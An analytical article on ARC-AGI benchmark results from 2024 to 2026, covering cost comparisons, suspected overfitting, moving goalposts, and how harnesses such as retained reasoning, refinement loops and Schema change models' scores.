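These forecasts about ARC are easy to check. Whether o3 was also a good reason to expect AGI sooner depends on how closely ARC scores are related to progress toward AGI, which is still disputed.

### Whether cost should count

o3 gained 12 percentage points by using 172 times as much computing power. If reports left out the cost, a company could buy a higher score just by sampling more answers. The Foundation therefore began requiring a cost figure with every score, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources".

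In April 2025, o3 at its medium setting solved 2.9% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $2.52 per puzzle. In December, according to ARC Prize (2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, so the improvement did not come from spending more on each one. On the games, with the software that preserved its reasoning between moves, a full run of GPT-6 Astra cost $23,457 with reasoning turned off but $17,332 at the maximum setting, presumably because the model wasted less effort on the wrong approach.

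The reported price of a run can change even when the computation stays the same. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* recorded the first published price of running o3 on the 400 public puzzles, $6,677. The ARC Prize Foundation had to guess at a rate because OpenAI had not set one. In March 2025 it switched to the rate for another OpenAI model, which raised the figure to $66,772. In December 2025 it switched again, to $80 per million tokens, at which the same run would cost about $8,900.

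A more basic problem is that the price of a test leaves out the cost of training. Suppose one company trains a model on a million ARC-like puzzles, so that it answers new ones almost immediately, while another company's model must work out each rule from scratch. The first model will be cheaper to run and so look more efficient. By Chollet's definition it is less intelligent, because it needed far more experience to reach the same skill.

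The comparison with people is also less simple than it looks. GPT-6 Astra's best result, 99.9%, cost $18,817 for the whole semi-private set of 55 games:

$18,817 / 55 ≈ $342 per game

The Foundation paid its human testers $115 per session, and they tried about nine games each, so an attempt cost about $12.78. On these figures the model cost 27 times as much as a person. But most attempts by people fail, while the model finished practically every game. If people complete 42% of games, as they did on the public set, and get a $5 bonus for each one, then a completed game costs

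$12.78 / 0.42 + $5 ≈ $35

and the model is only about ten times as expensive. The hidden games are harder, which would narrow the gap further. For comparison, o3 in December 2024 cost about $27 per puzzle in its cheaper mode and $4,560 in the other, at the latest rate, when a person cost about $5.

ARC Prize points out that the payment to people mostly covers their time. The energy a tester's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. Comparing that with an API price isn't fair either, because the price also covers hardware and staff. Cost is a poor measure of intelligence, though considering it is a good way to guard against brute force and is useful to anyone deciding whether to hire a person or use a model.

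### Gaps between public and hidden scores

If a company had trained its model on the public evaluation puzzles, the model should do worse on the semi-private ones. o3 did do worse:

| Samples per puzzle | Public | Semi-private | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 82.8% | 75.7% | 7.1 points |
| 1,024 | 91.5% | 87.5% | 4.0 points |

These gaps are weak evidence of overfitting. There were only 100 semi-private puzzles, so the difference has a standard error of nearly five points in the first row and between three and four in the second. The two sets also weren't equally hard. The small Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored 41% on the public set and 32% on the semi-private one. For both sets, it trained on the examples but not the test answers, so its nine-point gap probably reflects harder semi-private puzzles, though its builders may have tuned the design on the public set.

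Chollet and colleagues tried to make the public and hidden sets of ARC-AGI-2 equally difficult, so a gap between scores on the two sets is more informative there. A gap is less informative on ARC-AGI-3, because the Foundation deliberately made the public games easier. Even a fair comparison of the sets would not reveal whether a model had practised on a wide range of ARC-like puzzles.

### Practice on lookalike puzzles

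In *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation wrote that it believed this kind of practice had happened with both sets of grid puzzles and had left models with less adapting to do during the test. A Fast Company article quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* calls this "preemptive brute forcing".

The Foundation's main published clue comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files store colours as numbers, and the Foundation's prompt contained only the numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. Yet the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC uses those colours for 3 and 6, so the model had evidently seen ARC data and recognized the format.

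That is good evidence of exposure, but ARC has been public since 2019, so a model could have learned the colour code from web pages or published solvers. The quotation doesn't show that Google generated practice puzzles, or that the exposure improved the score. ARC Prize acknowledges it can't tell whether the overfitting was deliberate, or exactly how much it helped.

Some evidence also counts against a simple version of the claim. In 2025, reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved every problem in a leading programming contest, whereas domain-specific overfitting would be expected to produce gains on ARC alone. The Foundation argues that reasoning models do well wherever they have broad knowledge of a field and a way to check answers during training. This fits the results, but it implies that ARC is one of several fields that models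 have learned, which is a much milder criticism than overfitting to a benchmark. Generated puzzles also don't always help, as Nguyen and Trinh found with theirs.

### New versions and moving goalposts

The Foundation responded to rising scores by releasing harder tests. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* reports that GPT-4.5 and o3-mini both scored 0% when ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. A year later, no model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses games instead of puzzles. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 still scored only 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose much faster on the games than they had on the puzzles. The ARC-AGI-3 scores here all use the Foundation's standard harness, and some models score far higher with other software.

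| Date | General-purpose model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 (medium) | 2.9% | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | above 90% | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 81.2% |

The July row is the best evidence here that skill at the grid puzzles was partly specific to them. GPT-5.6 had almost mastered the grids but could barely play the games, although part of that gap came from the harness. The recovery by September is harder to interpret. The games had been public since March, so developers could have trained models on similar ones. But models also made large advances in mathematics and other fields during those months, so general improvement could also explain the recovery.

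Scores are low at launch partly because the Foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. When it made ARC-AGI-2, it left out the puzzles that brute force could solve. A score near zero on a new version is therefore weak evidence of how capable a model is overall.

This is also why people accuse ARC's makers, and AI sceptics generally, of moving the goalposts. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived", and Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* criticizes Huang for never defining AGI, and Marcus for switching from a definition he had helped write to ten requirements, some of them closer to superintelligence. The Hacker News commenter intenex argued that a model and harness that together get a near-perfect score must be "effectively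 AGI".

The Foundation replies in *ARC-AGI-3* that it measures the gap between AI and people, which is "definitionally a moving target". This fits Chollet's standard for AGI, which is met when nobody can still devise tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. He stated it in December 2024, before the Foundation released ARC-AGI-2, and has kept to it since.

A poster in the forum thread predicted that models would do well on ARC-AGI-3, that Chollet would say the companies had gamed it, and that he would then release ARC-AGI-4. Models have since done well, and ARC-AGI-4 is on its way. But the ARC Prize Foundation called GPT-6 Astra's score "meaningful progress towards generalization" rather than dismissing it as gaming.

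Suitable tasks do seem to be getting harder to find, since the ones AI still fails at launch now take people much longer too. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2, and the designers of the games allowed about 20 minutes for each game.

ARC-AGI-4 may go further in this direction. The Foundation plans to release it in the first quarter of 2027, and Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. Many people find it hard to come up with new ideas on demand. If ordinary testers can't do the tasks easily, a low AI score would no longer show the kind of gap that Chollet's standard is about.

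## Experiments that change the harness or check the model's rule

When a company releases a new model, the training and the harness have often both changed. An experiment that changes only the harness is easier to interpret. If the score jumps, the new harness caused the increase, and people can inspect it to see how much knowledge of ARC its builders put into it.

### Thousands of programs from GPT-4o

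Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, ran an early experiment of this kind in June 2024. His solver showed GPT-4o each puzzle as an image and text, and had it write about 8,000 Python programs that might carry out the rule. The solver ran the programs on the examples, had GPT-4o repair some that failed, and submitted the output of programs that got every example right. With three guesses per puzzle, it solved 50% of a sample of the public evaluation set.

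Chollet and colleagues report that a version of the solver with fewer programs and two guesses scored 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private set. GPT-4o scored 9% and 5% on the same sets when asked directly for the answer. Because the solver did as well on hidden puzzles as on public ones, memorized answers can't explain much of its score.

Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points to the score. On that trend, reaching 70% would have taken about two million programs per puzzle. With revision, the solver solved about a fifth of the puzzles it would otherwise have failed.

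Chollet had argued on a podcast that a language model learns nothing new while in use. Greenblatt thought his result contradicted this. If GPT-4o had learned nothing from the examples in its prompt, its programs would have been close to random, and 8,000 random programs would almost never include a correct one. But his solver combines a language model with program search, so the result could also support Chollet's view that progress would come from combining the two.

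Readers of the Redwood Research blog argued over who deserved the credit. One called the method "less 'reasoning' and more luck" and wanted to see it work with fewer than 500 programs. Greenblatt replied that an updated version scored 36% with about 256. Another reader thought the intelligence lay in Greenblatt's "own cleverness in reshaping the problem". He partly agreed, since he had spent much of his time writing prompts and making the grids legible to GPT-4o, but he pointed out that people also depend on teaching and tools.

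The 256-program result is fairly good evidence against the luck objection. It doesn't resolve the objection about Greenblatt's contribution, because he designed the text format, the worked examples and the selection procedure for ARC grids. Greenblatt also doubted that solving ARC this way would indicate general intelligence.

### Refinement loops

Later harnesses replaced the single large batch of programs with repeated rounds of improvement. In the refinement loop that ARC Prize (2025) describes, a model proposes several candidate rules, the harness tests them on the examples, and the model uses the results to write better candidates until one reproduces every example. Jeremy Berman's version evolves rules written in English, while Eric Pang's evolves Python programs and builds up a library of reusable pieces.

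Poetiq, a company that builds such harnesses, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. The cost per puzzle rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. Some of the gain may come from making more attempts rather than from the harness's design. Testing this would require spending the same $31 per puzzle on ordinary samples from Gemini 3 Pro and measuring how far the score rose.

Poetiq also reported a similar improvement with Claude Opus 4.5, so its loop is not specific to one model. This doesn't show that the loop works on other kinds of tasks, and ARC Prize called the refinement harnesses it had seen domain-specific. The loop needs examples that a program can check, which many other tasks lack.

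Reasoning models already do some of this revision without an outside loop. During one puzzle, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that it needed to "re-examine the box configuration". Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 tokens on another puzzle, which Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 was scoring far higher on ARC-AGI-2 than Poetiq's loop had seven months earlier. Models had either become better at revising their own work or been trained on enough similar puzzles to need less revision.

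### A handcrafted harness on the games

Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses while they could see only three of the public games. It then tested the harnesses on the full public set. A team at Duke University had built a harness that lets a model write Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the game TR87 without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both with and without the harness.

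The Foundation concludes in *ARC-AGI-3* that the model can read the grids and use the controls, since it could not otherwise have scored 97.1%. It also concludes that engineered harnesses cannot be used to measure progress toward AGI, because success on games their builders have seen does not carry over to new ones.

The first conclusion is sound, but this example doesn't fully support the second. TR87 was not one of the three games available to the researchers, so the harness did carry over to at least one new game. The two scores are better evidence that a harness can help enormously on one game and not at all on another, which is still a good reason to test harnesses on hidden games.

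At first, the Foundation gave every model on its official leaderboard the same short prompt, which said only that the model was playing a game, should try to win, and would see its whole reply again on the next turn.

### Remembering between moves

This minimal setup also affected the scores, as OpenAI found when it looked into GPT-5.6's poor result in July 2026. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

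OpenAI reran the public games with two features from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarizes old material when the record gets too long. GPT-5.6's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI added both features together, so the scores don't show how much each one helped.

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard setup, without company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. The dispute then became about whether ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features available for Claude, which would have made the setup less equal than it looked.

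OpenAI's result also doesn't show that GPT-5.6 was better than Claude Opus 5, which had just scored 30.2% on the harder semi-private games. GPT-5.6 had scored 7.8% on those games with the official harness. If the harder games reduced its new score in the same proportion as its official-harness score, it would get about 22%.

By September, the Foundation was reporting two scores. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction, much as OpenAI had proposed. GPT-6 Astra's best scores on the semi-private games were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. It still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning was turned off.

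ARC Prize found that, with the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored higher with reasoning off (35.2%) than at the low reasoning setting (17.5%). This is likely because a model without private reasoning works through more of the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

Constantin (2026) objected in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. The objection is right, but the headline overstates it. On the Standard harness alone, OpenAI's models rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. GPT-5.6 had similar memory features when it scored 38.3% on the easier public games, so those features can't explain 99.9% on the harder games unless the model also improved.

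By December, several models were near the maximum with the adapter, but their Standard scores were far apart:

| Model | Standard harness | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The later Standard scores come from Faisal, who attributes the higher scores for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra to the adapter. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but that run presumably used the adapter too. *Results* also lists Gemini 4 Carbon, another Google model, at 99.09%.

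Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, so the choice of harness changes which model scores highest. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 are nearly tied in the right-hand column and 31 points apart in the other. The Standard harness seems to largely measure how well a model writes notes for itself. That is a useful skill, and the Foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to pass under those conditions. But the adapter is closer to how the human testers played, because people don't forget their own thoughts after each move.

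### Where memory ends and strategy begins

OpenAI already used retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding software, and had not designed either for ARC. Neither contains any information about the games, so the jump in scores they produce is poor evidence of benchmark-specific engineering. By contrast, the Foundation's program that replays human moves consists entirely of knowledge about particular games.

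Schema, a harness released in July 2026, is harder to classify. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it has a model decide which objects and variables matter, write the game's mechanics as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 38.3% on the same games with OpenAI's memory features.

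Part of this came from reruns. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. People got only one attempt per game. The harness was also tested only on the public games, which are easier and which anyone could study. Still, reruns are unlikely to explain a difference of 57 points.

As described, Schema's instructions contain a method but no solutions to particular games. The method, writing down a hypothesis and testing it, is very general. But Schema's developers knew that ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, deterministic worlds whose rules fit in a short program, and they told the model to look for such a program. By the Foundation's definition, this is an ARC-specific strategy, even though the same approach might help a scientist.

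Soon afterwards, GPT-6 Astra did much of this without such detailed direction. ARC Prize let it run code through a harness called PRO-LONG, and it built its own tools for each game. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat, for moving patrols, and for comparing its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize cautions that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so the result reflects the model and its tools together.

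The line between memory and strategy is therefore clear at the extremes but not in the middle, and it moves as models improve. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation predicted that companies would train models to use the best harness ideas, as they had with chain-of-thought reasoning, which began as an outside technique. Once that happens, the harness no longer shows how much help the model had.

A better way to classify a harness is to test it, unchanged, on hidden games and on unrelated work. Retained reasoning and compaction pass both tests, since they help on the hidden games and OpenAI relies on them for ordinary tasks. The Duke approach has also gained support. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox, lead author on the Duke harness paper, and co-authors won first place in the 2026 paper contest for a system that gives a model its complete history and lets it search that history with code.

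### Right answers from unintended rules

A harness experiment shows what helps a model reach the right answer, but not which rule the model used. Suppose the intended rule of a puzzle is to keep the tallest shape, and in every example the tallest shape also has the most cells. A solver that keeps the shape with the most cells will get full marks without using height.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Melanie Mitchell's group gave people and models puzzles from ConceptARC, each of which tests one of 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside, or top and bottom. The researchers asked for a rule as well as an answer, and judged whether each rule was wrong, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or captured the intended idea.

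When the models received the grids as text, the best of them were about as accurate as people. But their rules captured the intended idea much less often than people's did, and relied more on surface features of the grids. When the models received images, their accuracy fell sharply. Many of their rules were still right, but they often failed to apply them. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' ability at abstraction with text and understated it with images.

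This is good evidence against treating the text scores of 2025 models as a measure of humanlike abstraction, but weaker evidence that those models could not reason. The puzzle's author decides which rule is intended, and a model that receives colours as numbers may reasonably find patterns that a person looking at coloured shapes would not. If two rules fit all the examples, choosing the unintended one isn't a logical mistake.

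A solver's written explanation can also mislead, because a model's stated rule may not be the one that produced its answer, and people can often do things they can't explain well. Related problems like those in *PotARCin* are a more reliable test. ARC-AGI-3 includes a similar test, because later levels of a game combine and extend the mechanics of earlier ones.

### Replays of the games

The Foundation's replays show this happening. ARC Prize staff went through 160 replays for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. They wrote out the correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding agents compare it with the models' moves and reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

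In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly inferring that clicking teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, but the model kept clicking on targets, never recovered, and scored about 2% on the game. Nobody could have detected this mistake from the first level's result alone.

ARC Prize found two other common mistakes. The models often worked out what a key did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 found that one key rotated a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but never worked out that it should use them together to copy a target picture. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Breakout or Tetris, and wasted moves testing rules from those games.

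The two models failed differently. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory and acted on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, sometimes including the right one, but kept returning to other possibilities instead of making a plan. ARC Prize treated this as a difference in how the models form theories. OpenAI's later experiment suggests another explanation for GPT-5.5's behavior, since a model that loses its reasoning after every move would also keep reopening questions it had settled. The comparison is also weaker because GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal tests, so ARC Prize had to run it in a separate mode that asked for more explanation.

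The Decoder reports that by late July, Claude Opus 5 had solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. The model translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. ARC Prize attributed its lead to better reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra's notes used algebraic shorthand to record object positions, what each control did, and the order of planned moves. With the adapter, the model averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize noticed that once a frontier model had worked out a game's mechanics, it usually played about as efficiently as people or more so.

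These replays don't repeat the ConceptARC study, because ARC Prize picked out striking examples and did not report how often GPT-6 Astra won a level with a wrong rule. The adapter also hides the model's private reasoning from the testers, which makes the highest-scoring setup harder to inspect. The action counts are better evidence, because a player with a wrong rule can get through one easy level by luck but is very unlikely to finish nearly every level of 55 unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need.
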